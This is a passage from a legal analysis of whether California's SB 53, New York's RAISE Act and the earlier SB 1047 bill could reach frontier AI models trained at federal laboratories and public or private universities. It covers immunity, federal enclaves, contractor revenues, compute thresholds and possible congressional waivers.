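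In *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with both men. Justice Sonia Sotomayor looked mainly at whether New Jersey had made the agency a separate body liable for its own judgments, and concluded that it had. The agency was a corporation that could sue, hold property, sign contracts and borrow, and under state law its debts were not the state's. The Governor's power to veto the board's decisions was not enough to make the agency part of the state. The Court also gave little weight to the statute's description of the agency as an "instrumentality of the State".

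Many public universities are corporations too. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026) warned that a public university might lose its immunity if it is separately incorporated and the state has no formal duty to pay judgments against it.

The Ninth Circuit considered the point five months later in *Nilsen v. University of Washington*, a case brought by employees whom the university had dismissed for not being vaccinated against COVID-19. Judge Tallman (2026) held that the university was still an arm of the state. Washington's territorial legislature had set up a university in 1863 as a corporation that could sue and be sued. In 1890 the new state replaced it with an institution that was not a corporation and lacked that power, and state law still treated the university as an agency. The evidence on who was liable for the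 university's debts was mixed.

UC is harder to classify. The state constitution calls the Regents a "corporation" and lets them sue, be sued and hold property. Tallman described the corporate form as a weighty consideration, and the University of Washington won partly because it lacked that form. The UC Office of the President says UC is formally a public trust that people sometimes call a "public corporation" for convenience, but after *Galette* the label will matter less than UC's powers.

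UC's best reply is that a judgment against it is a legal obligation of California, which nobody disputed in the Livermore case. If that is correct, UC differs from New Jersey Transit on one of the two most important points. The Supreme Court did not re-examine UC's status in 1997, and older Ninth Circuit decisions treat UC as an arm of the state. A court applying *Galette* today would probably presume that UC is separate from the state, and UC would need clear evidence of the state's liability to overcome that presumption.

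Greater freedom from California's legislature therefore makes it harder for UC to show that a lawsuit against it is really a lawsuit against the state.

#### Example – UC offers a model to hospitals in New York

Suppose UC trains a frontier model in California and sells access to hospitals in New York, but does not file a disclosure statement or publish a framework.

New York would first have to show that the RAISE Act covers UC. The academic exemption would not help UC, because UC is not in New York and is selling a service. But UC is still governmental, so it is probably not a "person". Losing immunity under *Galette* would not make it a nongovernmental organisation. Cities are governmental even though they are not arms of the state.

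If New York amended the act to include public universities, the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether UC is an arm of California or a separate corporation. If UC is an arm of the state, it could have a New York court dismiss the Attorney General's claim. Otherwise, it would have to defend itself, like New Jersey Transit, and could face a civil penalty.

### Private universities

Private universities have none of these protections. Stanford is a "person" under both laws, has no constitutional independence from the legislature, and cannot claim a state's immunity from suit. If it runs a federal laboratory, it can use the same federal defences as a company.

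| University | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Immunity from suit in another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain after *Galette* |
| SUNY | Unclear | Probably not covered | Long recognised, but SUNY is also a corporation |
| Stanford | Covered | Covered for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | None |
| Cornell | Covered if SB 53 reaches developers outside California | Exempt for academic research | None |

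The difference is sharpest within California, because SB 53 has no academic exemption. Suppose Stanford and UC Berkeley each train a frontier model for research and let scientists elsewhere download it. Stanford would have all the duties of a large frontier developer because its revenues are high enough. Berkeley would probably have no duties under SB 53, although its model could be just as dangerous.

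## How would the laws apply at Livermore, Berkeley and Brookhaven?

The University of California (UC) holds the federal contract to run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and employs the scientists there. A private company that UC partly owns runs Lawrence Livermore. SB 53 probably covers the company but not the university, so the developer of a frontier model trained at Livermore could have state duties that the developer of an identical model trained at Berkeley would not. Brookhaven, on Long Island, also has a private operator, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

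| | Livermore | Berkeley | Brookhaven | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Federal | Mostly UC | Federal | Federal |
| Main computer | El Capitan (classified) | Doudna (open research) | Smaller machines for physics data | Small research machines |
| Contract holder | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | UC | Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC | None |
| Employer of the scientists | The company | UC | The company | The Navy |
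| State law | SB 53 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 53 |

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, is the simplest case because the Navy owns the campus and the professors are federal employees. The school would need far larger computers to train a frontier model, but if the professors trained one on the school's own computers, SB 53 would probably not cover the professors or the school. If California amended the law to cover them, intergovernmental immunity would block every duty it imposed. If the school hired a company to design and carry out the training, the company would be the developer, and the case would be more like Livermore's.

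### When is federal land a federal enclave?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may not apply on some federal land, no matter who trains the model. Article I of the US Constitution lets Congress "exercise exclusive Legislation" over places that the federal government buys, with the state legislature's consent, for forts, arsenals and "other needful Buildings". Land under exclusive federal jurisdiction is called a federal enclave.

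A state can consent when the federal government buys the land, or later cede jurisdiction over land the government already owns. The government can also keep exclusive jurisdiction over land when a territory becomes a state. A state that consents or cedes jurisdiction can attach conditions. If it keeps full power to apply its own laws alongside federal ones, the land is not an enclave.

Federal ownership alone therefore does not give the federal government jurisdiction over a site. Since 1940, the state's agreement has not been enough either, because a federal statute requires the government to accept jurisdiction formally, usually by notifying the governor. Until it does, the law presumes that it has not accepted jurisdiction. In *Adams v. United States* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court had lacked jurisdiction when it convicted three soldiers of a rape at an Army camp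 in Louisiana, because the government owned the camp but had never given notice.

When land becomes a federal enclave, the state laws already in force there generally continue as federal law until Congress replaces them. *James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940) concerned a worker who fell to his death while building a post office in New York City. New York's labour law, which predated the transfer of jurisdiction, required builders to lay planks over exposed beams. The Supreme Court let the worker's family rely on it.

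State laws passed after a state cedes land to the federal government normally do not apply there. In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), a contractor's former employee sued over his dismissal from a job at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The Tenth Circuit barred his claims because New Mexico law had not recognised them when the state ceded the land in 1954.

There are two main exceptions. Congress can allow newer state laws to apply, as it did for workers' compensation in the statute at issue in *Goodyear*. A state's updates to an older scheme can also apply. In *Paul*, the Supreme Court said that California's current milk prices could apply on an enclave if the same basic scheme had been in force when the government acquired the land.

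Neither exception is likely to make the AI laws apply in an enclave. Congress has not adopted them for enclaves, and no older state scheme required AI developers to publish frameworks or report incidents. If Livermore is an enclave, even SB 53's whistleblower protection, which California could otherwise enforce against a contractor, would probably not apply to people who work there.

Enclave protection depends on where work is done, not on whether it is federal. An AI company that trained its own commercial model at an enclave could therefore rely on it too, but would lose the protection when it released the model elsewhere in California. A laboratory operator might also have duties that arise outside the site. Lawrence Livermore National Security's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* lists its first head office on Holmes Street, in the city of Livermore. California could argue that a company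 with an office in the city must publish its framework from there, but a court would probably find this unpersuasive if the framework covered only work on the enclave.

#### Status of the three sites

**How the laws would apply at Livermore is unclear.** The laboratory has two federally owned sites, 770 acres at Livermore and a 7,000-acre test site to the southeast, according to the Department of Energy's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Site Overview* (2020). The Navy bought the Livermore land in 1942, after the notice rule took effect, so a lawyer would need to find a notice of acceptance and read its terms.

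The *Miklosy* lawsuit is weak evidence that Livermore is not an enclave. California's Supreme Court dismissed it because of the "plain language" of the state's whistleblower law, according to Physics Today's *State supreme court dismisses LLNL whisteblower lawsuit* (2008). The law was passed long after the Navy bought the site, so it should not have applied if Livermore were an enclave. But courts often do not consider enclave status unless one side raises it.

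**Berkeley is very probably not a federal enclave.** UC owns most of the land and leases parts of it to the federal government. For that land to be an enclave, California would have had to cede jurisdiction over its own university's property, which would be unusual, and there is no sign that it did.

**Brookhaven's status is also unclear.** The laboratory occupies the former Camp Upton, an Army training camp from the First World War. The government appears to have acquired much of the land before 1940, when courts could presume that it had accepted jurisdiction if the state had agreed. Brookhaven's status therefore depends mainly on what New York agreed to, and it may differ between parcels.

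These questions can stay open for decades. The California Department of Justice's *Jurisdictional Status of Fort Irwin National Training Center* (2024) gave guidance on whether an Army base in the Mojave Desert was an enclave. The state and federal governments had both filed briefs on the question in a lawsuit against a contractor, Peraton.

### Could Livermore train a frontier model?

El Capitan could train a model above the 10^26 threshold in one to two months if it did nothing else. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked it second in the world in June 2026, at 1.809 × 10^18 operations per second. That test uses 64-bit numbers, which suit physics simulations, but AI developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process much faster.

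Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips in El Capitan. AMD gives each chip a peak rate of 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training never reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. The calculation below assumes 40% utilisation, which is reasonable for a well-run training project but might be optimistic for a machine designed for simulations.

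1. All the chips together have a 16-bit peak of 46,080 × 980.6 trillion, or about 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second.
2. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives about 5.5 million seconds, or 64 days.

| Type of arithmetic | El Capitan's peak, operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation | At least 10^20 per second? |
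|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit or 32-bit (matrix) | 5.6 × 10^18 | 512 days | No |
| TF32, a reduced form of 32-bit | 2.3 × 10^19 | 128 days | No |
| 16-bit | 4.5 × 10^19 | 64 days | No |
| 8-bit | 9.0 × 10^19 | 32 days | No, by about 10% |
| 8-bit, counting skipped operations | 1.8 × 10^20 | Not comparable | Yes |

At 20% utilisation, each run would take twice as long. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 chips, which would add only about 3% to the times. For 16-bit arithmetic, the laboratory's hardware page gives El Capitan a peak of 1.8 × 10^19 operations per second, about 40% of what AMD's figures imply. That lower peak would lengthen a 16-bit run to about 159 days.

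El Capitan is classified and mainly serves the nuclear weapons program, so officials would have to set aside weapons simulations for a long training run. Tuolumne, Livermore's unclassified machine of the same design, has a tenth as many chips and would need about 320 days to reach 10^26 operations, even with 8-bit arithmetic. Any Livermore model above that threshold would therefore probably come from the classified computer, which makes secrecy central to the state's case.

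#### SB 1047's cluster threshold

El Capitan would have fallen just short of the computing capacity in SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster, unless operations that the chips skip were counted. The text in AGORA required a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of at least 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second between machines. El Capitan meets the network requirement, with four 200-gigabit connections for every group of four chips.

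The skipped operations come from a feature called sparsity. If at least half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. AMD counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised rate. Under the better reading, only operations the chip performs count, so El Capitan stays below the threshold. A state lawyer could point out, however, that the doubled rate is the highest theoretical rate the manufacturer publishes.

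El Capitan fell only about 4,900 chips short of the threshold. Adding Tuolumne and a smaller unclassified machine called RZAdams would bring the total to 1.004 × 10^20. But the three computers are in separate security zones, and the bill counted only machines on a connected high-speed network.

If El Capitan had met the definition, the bill's customer checks would have suited it poorly. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sandia also use it for weapons research. Livermore's operator would have had to record their "business purpose" before a large run and give the records to California's Attorney General on request. Federal secrecy law would have overridden much of that duty.

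To be covered by SB 1047, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, measured at average cloud prices even if the government already owned the computer. A 64-day run on El Capitan uses about 71 million chip-hours, so it would exceed that threshold if comparable chips rented for more than about $1.41 an hour. A 32-day run would exceed it if they rented for more than about $2.83.

### Who would be the developer at Livermore?

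If Livermore's own scientists trained the model, the developer would be Lawrence Livermore National Security, a limited liability company that took over the laboratory in October 2007. The company employs the staff and exists only to run the laboratory. In its report for 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) names Bechtel, UC, BWX Technologies and Amentum as the organizations behind the company.

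The company that runs Livermore has a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Federal officials there grade the company's work every year, as in the agency's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2024). Because the company contracts directly with a federal body, it can use SB 53's exception for federal contracts that strictly conflict with the law.

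#### Do reimbursed costs count as "gross revenues"?

The laboratory's funds totaled $3.706 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, of which $89 million came from non-federal and other sources. The operator is well above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer if the federal money counts as its revenue, but almost certainly below the threshold if only its fee and non-federal income count.

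The gap was already large when the government first awarded the contract. Physics Today's *LLNL contract* (2007) described a management contract worth $45.5 million a year, apparently meaning the fee, while the Department of Energy estimated that it would cost almost $1.7 billion a year.

The company could argue that money it spends for the government is not its own revenue. The government pays for and owns the laboratory's supplies, and the company can keep only its fee. Similarly, an estate agent who passes a buyer's payment on to the seller does not usually count the whole price as income.

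California has the slightly better argument. "Gross" normally means before expenses, and a builder on a cost-plus contract would count the client's reimbursements as revenue. In *United States v. New Mexico*, the federal government argued that money it advanced to laboratory contractors was not taxable gross receipts, and lost, though a tax case does not decide what SB 53 means. SB 53's purpose also favours the state. Under the text in AGORA, a state department must recommend yearly updates so that the large-developer category reaches "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory that spends $3.7 billion a year fits that description regardless of who provides the money.

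#### Are the owners affiliates?

SB 53 also counts the revenues of a developer's affiliates, so the operator's status could depend on who controls it. UC and Bechtel each provided half of the operator's capital. Each appoints three of the six voting governors, although other owners help choose one of Bechtel's three. UC appoints the chair, who breaks ties on most decisions.

On those terms, UC controls most of what the company does. But UC is probably not a "person" under SB 53, and only a person can be an affiliate. UC's revenues may therefore not count, even though UC is the owner most likely to control the company.

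Bechtel counts as a person, but it cannot win a vote if UC's governors oppose it. It can block decisions that must be unanimous, such as settling major lawsuits. California might quote a 2007 *Physics Today* article that called Bechtel the "lead partner" at Livermore, but a court should give more weight to the voting rules. If the court decided that a power to block important decisions is enough for control, Bechtel's revenues would count, and the company that runs Livermore would be a large developer even without its federal reimbursements.

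UC, California's own public university, would also pay part of any state fine, because federal cost rules generally leave the operator to pay fines itself. Under the agreement, Battelle, a nonprofit subcontractor, bears 5% of any loss, and the owners share the rest. UC's share of a $1 million fine would be about $345,000.

#### Is giving a model to the Department deployment?

Deployment means making a model available to a third party. When an AI company sells a model to the Department of Energy, the Department is clearly a third party. It is less clearly one at Livermore, because the government may own the model from the start.

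The operator could argue that it cannot make a model available to the model's owner, and that the Department is the other party to the contract, not a third party. The second argument is weaker because "third party" in SB 53 most naturally means anyone other than the developer, and the operator is legally separate from the Department.

The state's reading is more likely to prevail when federal officials start using a model that only the laboratory's scientists had used. If the operator also gave the model to scientists at Los Alamos, which has a different operator, that would be deployment even if the Department did not count as a third party.

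If the handover counts as deployment, the operator must publish a transparency report, which must include risk summaries if the operator is a large developer. National security redactions could remove most of the content. If the handover does not count as deployment, the model remains in internal use, and a large developer must keep sending summaries of its assessments of the risks from that use to the state.

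#### Which duties would survive at Livermore?

If Livermore is not a federal enclave, California could regulate the operator's own business conduct but not how it carries out a federal program, so SB 53's ban on retaliation has the best chance of applying. The law's whistleblower rules also require a large developer to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement would cause more trouble, because some directors might have no need to know the details of a classified project. Federal secrecy law would prevail, and the company would have to remove those details or limit who saw the report.

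The requirement to report incidents would probably apply too, but the company might not be allowed to disclose much about incidents on El Capitan. If the company is a large developer, California might also be able to require it to publish the parts of a framework that cover its own managers and staff training.

### Berkeley's open computer

Lawrence Berkeley houses the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, which provides computing time to more than 10,000 researchers, mostly at universities and other laboratories. The Department announced the center's next machine, Doudna, in May 2025 and planned to have it running in late 2026. Dell is the supplier, and the machine uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

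Doudna could meet SB 1047's cluster threshold with far fewer chips than El Capitan has. At the performance Nvidia announced in 2025, about 6,000 Vera Rubin processors would reach 10^20 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with exactly that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

SB 1047 covered only nongovernmental operators, so the University of California would not have had to check the customers of Doudna, Berkeley's supercomputer. The bill could have applied to the private company that runs Livermore's classified computer, but that computer has few outside users. Customer checks would have been more useful at Berkeley, where thousands of people from other institutions can apply for time.

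#### UC trains the model

If Berkeley Lab's own staff trained a frontier model for the Department, UC would be the developer, and SB 53 would probably not apply. A City of Berkeley ordinance on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk would not apply either, because SB 53 overrides any such local law adopted since the start of 2025.

If a court held that UC is a person, UC would be a large developer and would have to rely on the same immunity argument as Livermore's operator. UC's ownership of the land would not help California much, because in *Boeing* the Ninth Circuit protected federal cleanup work on a site that a private company mostly owned. But UC would have fewer secrecy objections than Livermore's operator, since Berkeley does little classified work.

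#### An outside user trains the model

At Berkeley, SB 53 is more likely to apply to outside users than to UC. Suppose the Department gives a Stanford research group enough time on Doudna to train a general-purpose model, and Stanford owns the result. Stanford would be the developer and would have to publish a framework, report incidents and protect its safety staff, just as if it had trained the model on a rented commercial cluster.

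Stanford could argue that state regulation interferes with a federal research program, but the argument is weak if the group chose the project and the Department only supplied the computer. The agreement for using the computer might restrict what Stanford can disclose. If Stanford signed that agreement with UC rather than a federal body, SB 53's contract exception, as worded, would not apply.

The result would be different if the Department had commissioned the model for its own use and directed the work. Stanford would then be acting as a federal contractor and would have a better argument against duties that interfered with the Department's instructions.

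### Brookhaven and remote training

Brookhaven Science Associates, a private limited liability company, has run Brookhaven since 1998. Battelle and the Research Foundation for SUNY, which acts for Stony Brook University, own the company. Stony Brook is a public university, but the RAISE Act covers the company because it is private. The Act's exemption for academic research does not apply, because the company is not an accredited college or university.

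The laboratory's budget is above $500 million, so the operator's status depends on the same question about reimbursed costs as at Livermore. The owners' revenues are less certain to count, because neither owner clearly controls the company if neither can outvote the other.

Brookhaven's own computers mostly process data from physics experiments and are much too small for a frontier training run. Its scientists would more likely use a larger machine elsewhere, such as one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. New York's law could still apply, because the text published by the New York State Legislature covers models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state. If the team designs the model and directs its training from Long Island, New York could argue that part of the development happens there. If Brookhaven is an enclave, the operator could reply that a 2027 state law does not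 reach work done on the site, even though the land is still part of New York.

If Brookhaven is not an enclave, fewer duties would probably be enforceable there than at Livermore, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. The duty to report incidents is probably enforceable when the operator can release the information in time. The disclosure statement requirement is harder to defend at a federally owned site, because it resembles the permits in *Hancock*.

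New York also has more control than California over how often large developers submit summaries of internal risk. California lets them choose any reasonable schedule, but New York requires the regulator's agreement to any schedule other than every three months. A state official would therefore have a say in how often a federal laboratory reported on its own use of a model.

Brookhaven's operator, unlike Livermore's, could not rely on a federal contract exception. But because much of the laboratory's research is open, the operator would be well placed to argue that the Empire AI exemption makes the law discriminatory.

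### Likely outcomes

The table assumes that each model meets the definition of a frontier model and that the operators named above still hold their contracts. A new operator could have different owners and revenues, or be a public university. The confidence ratings refer to the legal predictions, because no court has tested either law at these sites.

| Who trains the model | Does the state law cover the developer? | Duties likely to survive | Confidence |
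|---|---|---|---|
| Navy employees at the Naval Postgraduate School | Probably not | None | High |
| Livermore's operator, if the site is not an enclave | Yes | Whistleblower protection; incident reports without classified details; perhaps the parts of a framework about the company itself | Medium |
| Livermore's operator, if the site is an enclave | Yes, by its wording | Probably none for work on the site | Medium; the land's status is unknown |
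| UC staff at Berkeley | Probably not | None under SB 53 | Medium |
| Stanford researchers using Doudna for their own project | Yes | Nearly all of SB 53 | High |
| Brookhaven's operator, if the site is not an enclave | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports; perhaps the parts of a framework about the company itself | Medium for reports, low for the framework |
| Brookhaven's operator, if the site is an enclave | Yes, by its wording | Probably none for work on the site | Medium; the land's status is unknown |

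## What could Congress, federal contracts or the states change?

The federal government can accept state rules for its AI work. Congress can do so by statute, and the Department of Energy can write similar duties into its laboratory contracts or adopt them for its own staff. States have fewer options, but they control their own purchases and, to varying degrees, their universities. In 2025 and 2026, however, most federal proposals on state AI laws aimed to limit them.

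### A waiver from Congress

Courts do not infer a waiver of federal immunity. If a statute could reasonably mean something less than consent to the state rule in question, the state loses, as Washington did over its Hanford law. Congress has therefore tended to allow state law to apply on federal land one subject at a time. In an example the U.S. Supreme Court gave in 1940, Congress had let state law govern lawsuits over accidental deaths on federal land. Courts held that this did not include workers' compensation claims, so Congress passed another statute to cover them.

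That 1936 statute, now section 3172 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, lets a state's workers' compensation authority apply state law to federal land, buildings and projects "in the same way and to the same extent" as if the state had exclusive jurisdiction there. The injured mechanic in *Goodyear* benefited from that phrase because Ohio also gave extra awards to workers at private plants. The federal government keeps its jurisdiction "for any other purpose", so California could not use the statute to demand reports about AI.

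A waiver for AI would have to answer some questions that the compensation statute answers and others that it could leave out.

| Question | Workers' compensation statute | What an AI waiver would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anyone working on federal property, but federal employees keep their own federal scheme | Agencies, contractors or both |
| Which duties? | State workers' compensation laws | A list, such as incident reports but not frameworks |
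| Who enforces them? | The state's compensation authority | A named state office |
| Are penalties allowed? | Not mentioned | An express answer |
| How are secrets protected? | Not mentioned | A procedure for classified information |

A waiver that covered only contractors would settle most potential disputes at Livermore and Brookhaven. Covering agencies would take more than a waiver. Even if Congress allowed states to regulate federal AI developers, SB 53 would probably not apply to the Department, and the RAISE Act certainly would not. The states would also have to amend their laws, or Congress would have to impose the duty itself.

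The compensation statute applies to places, which suits injuries because each one happens in a single state. But a team on Long Island may train a model on a computer in Tennessee and share it with scientists in California. An AI waiver would need to specify which state receives the report, or three states might each demand one. It should also mention federal enclaves, where a new state law would not otherwise apply.

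If Congress wants states to be able to fine federal facilities for breaking state rules, it needs to say so explicitly. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that statutes requiring federal facilities to obey state water and waste rules did not make the Department of Energy liable for fines for past violations. Congress then amended the waste statute to allow such fines.

Secrecy would be the hardest part of a waiver to draft. A waiver that did not mention classified information would probably leave the existing secrecy laws in force, so a weapons laboratory could withhold most of what a state wanted to know. Congress could instead have laboratories send full reports to a federal inspector general, who would pass an unclassified version to the state. It could also fund security clearances for a few state officials, though federal agencies would still decide who received them.

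A narrow waiver might require anyone who trains a frontier model at a federally owned laboratory to send the host state an unclassified report of each critical safety incident, on the same timetable as a private developer. It would leave the Department free to decide how to train and use its models. A broad waiver for "state laws on artificial intelligence" would seem to give the states more, but it would invite a dispute like the one Kentucky lost in *Hancock*, over whether consent to a state's standards includes consent to its permit requirements.

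### What the laboratory contract requires

The Department of Energy's *Contract clause* rule requires officials to put the department's standard clause, *Laws, Regulations, and DOE Directives* (2000), into every management and operating contract. The clause requires the contractor to comply with "applicable" federal, state and local laws unless the relevant regulator grants relief in writing.

The clause mostly repeats duties that already exist. If SB 53's reporting duty validly applies to Livermore's operator, an operator that ignores it also breaches its federal contract. If immunity blocks the duty, the duty is not "applicable" and the clause does not require the operator to comply with it. California gets no express right to enforce the clause in either case.

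The Department can attach two lists to the contract. List A names applicable laws for information only, and a contractor must obey an applicable law even if the list omits it. If the Department added SB 53 to List A, California could cite the entry as evidence that federal officials thought the law applied, but the entry would not waive federal immunity.

List B contains the Department's own directives, which the contractor must follow. The contracting officer, the federal official in charge of the contract, can add to this list without the contractor's agreement. The officer must first give written notice, and the contractor has 30 days to explain how the change would affect cost, schedule and technical performance. The officer must then announce the decision at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

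The Department could therefore write a directive that copied SB 53's main duties and add it to List B at every contractor-run laboratory. Immunity would be irrelevant, because the federal government would be giving instructions to its own contractor. The clause also makes the contractor pass its requirements on to subcontractors where necessary, so the directive could reach an AI company that trained a model under a subcontract. It would not automatically reach a company that trained its own model on a laboratory's computer under a research agreement, so the Department would have to put safety terms in that agreement.

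The Department could also use List B to block AI incident reports to California without going to court or asking Congress. If it added a directive forbidding the operator to send these reports to anyone outside the federal government, SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts would excuse the operator from sending them to the state. Brookhaven's operator has no such exception and would have to rely on immunity or preemption.

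The clause also requires the contractor to obtain any permits and licences the work needs, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. If the Department had no objection, Brookhaven's operator might file New York's disclosure statement and charge the cost to the contract. The limits of state power may therefore go untested unless the Department objects.

#### Who pays the fines?

The clause does not cover fines, so under the ordinary federal cost rules the contractor pays them unless it was following its contract or written federal instructions.

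If the officer tells Livermore's operator in writing not to report an incident to California, and the state seeks a $1 million penalty, federal funds would probably cover it. That would strengthen the operator's case, because California would in effect be fining the government for a federal official's decision. An operator that missed the deadline through carelessness would have to pay the fine itself and would have a much weaker defence.

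### Rules an agency sets for itself

The Department of Energy describes its directives as instructions for its own offices, and applies some of them to contracts as well. One AI safety directive could therefore cover both the civil servants at the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the contractors at the other 16 laboratories. The Navy would need its own rule, or the President could order every agency to adopt one.

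The obvious weakness is that the Department would supervise itself. The Secretary could suspend the directive when a project fell behind schedule, and people outside the Department might never find out. An inspector general could check compliance but could not stop a training run.

If such a directive qualified as federal guidance, California could designate it as a substitute for SB 53's incident reporting rules. A laboratory contractor could then report only to the Department, but would violate SB 53 if it failed to follow the directive. The state could enforce this arrangement only against contractors that its law already covers, so it would reduce conflict without extending the state's power.

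### State purchases, universities and voluntary reports

A state has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Rubenstein suggests that states could require bidders to disclose all their active government contracts, certify that they meet specified standards, and pass those terms on to subcontractors. He thinks such conditions are easiest to defend when they apply to all government contracts rather than singling out federal ones.

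Suppose California bought AI services only from companies that publish a safety framework for every frontier model they train. A company that works for the Department of Energy would have to meet the same condition as one that works for banks, and either could decline to sell to the state.

Suppose California applies the condition only to companies that train models for federal agencies. A company would lose state business or have extra work to do because it also serves the federal government. The state might call this a purchasing decision, but the company would reply that California was treating federal contractors worse than their competitors, which the Hanford decision forbids.

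Courts also look at whether a purchasing rule is really about the purchase. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labour law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck the policy down because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish labour violations, a job Congress had given to a federal board. A condition about the safety of the AI service California is buying would be legally much safer than one meant to change what a company does at Livermore. Even a neutral condition should exempt information that federal law forbids the company to disclose.

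State purchasing conditions would have less effect on the laboratories than on an AI company that sold to both California and the federal government. Livermore's operator, for example, exists only to run the laboratory, so it has little reason to care about losing California's business.

A state's public university, such as the University of California through its Regents, can negotiate safety terms in a laboratory contract. A state office could also invite federal laboratories to report incidents voluntarily, perhaps under a written agreement on timing and confidentiality. The Department might welcome this if local emergency services would have to respond to an accident, but the state could not penalise it for not reporting.

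### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Agencies also had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforced AI laws at odds with the order.

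The order does not repeal any state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the order itself cannot do this, so a court would block SB 53 only if the law broke another rule, such as the ban on states regulating the federal government.

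The order adds almost nothing for federal agencies, because they are already immune. It does provide a team of federal lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. That could make a lawsuit over the contractor-run laboratories at Livermore or Brookhaven more likely, though the government could already bring one, as it did over Hanford. A valid national reporting standard would help contractors more, because it would give them a preemption defence, but it is doubtful that the communications statutes give the Commission power over AI laboratories.

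The grant condition could have a wider effect. If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 in return for federal money, neither laboratory contractors nor anyone else would face the state's penalties. A safety employee might still be able to sue, because the agreement would bind only the state.

No court has yet endorsed the administration's wider theory of preemption. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal consumer law displaces state laws like Colorado's when they conflict with it. The executive order called for that statement to address state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, and SB 53 does not require this.

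In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens" on AI, according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the recommendations as nonbinding. The recommendations did not change the law at federal laboratories.

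The executive order said the White House's recommendation to Congress could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, the state's own purchase and use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A federal law that kept to those limits would therefore leave state purchasing conditions in place. A state might argue that SB 1047's requirement for cluster operators to check their customers was also a rule about computing infrastructure, although the order's phrase more naturally refers to where and how companies build data centers.

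### The House draft and its successor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would have left in place general laws, common law claims and rules on how people use or deploy AI.

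The draft would have replaced much of the state law it removed with similar federal duties. Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors. Developers would have had to report critical incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that these duties closely resemble those in the state laws but apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

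Like the executive order, the three-year bar would have changed almost nothing for federal agencies. It would have changed more for a laboratory contractor, and not always in the contractor's favour. The contractor could no longer have faced SB 53's framework duty, but intergovernmental immunity, which protects against state law, would not have shielded it from a duty imposed by Congress. If the federal framework duty covered the contractor, that duty would have been enforceable at Livermore even if the site is a federal enclave. Trahan's summary mentions no exemption for laboratory contractors, though the draft would again have raised the question of whether reimbursed costs count as revenue.

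The draft would also have covered thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so the theft of a model from El Capitan might have been reportable immediately.

Whistleblowers might have lost some protection under the draft. SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Laboratory staff would have lost less protection than employees of commercial AI companies, because a federal statute already protects contractors' employees who tell certain officials or managers about substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

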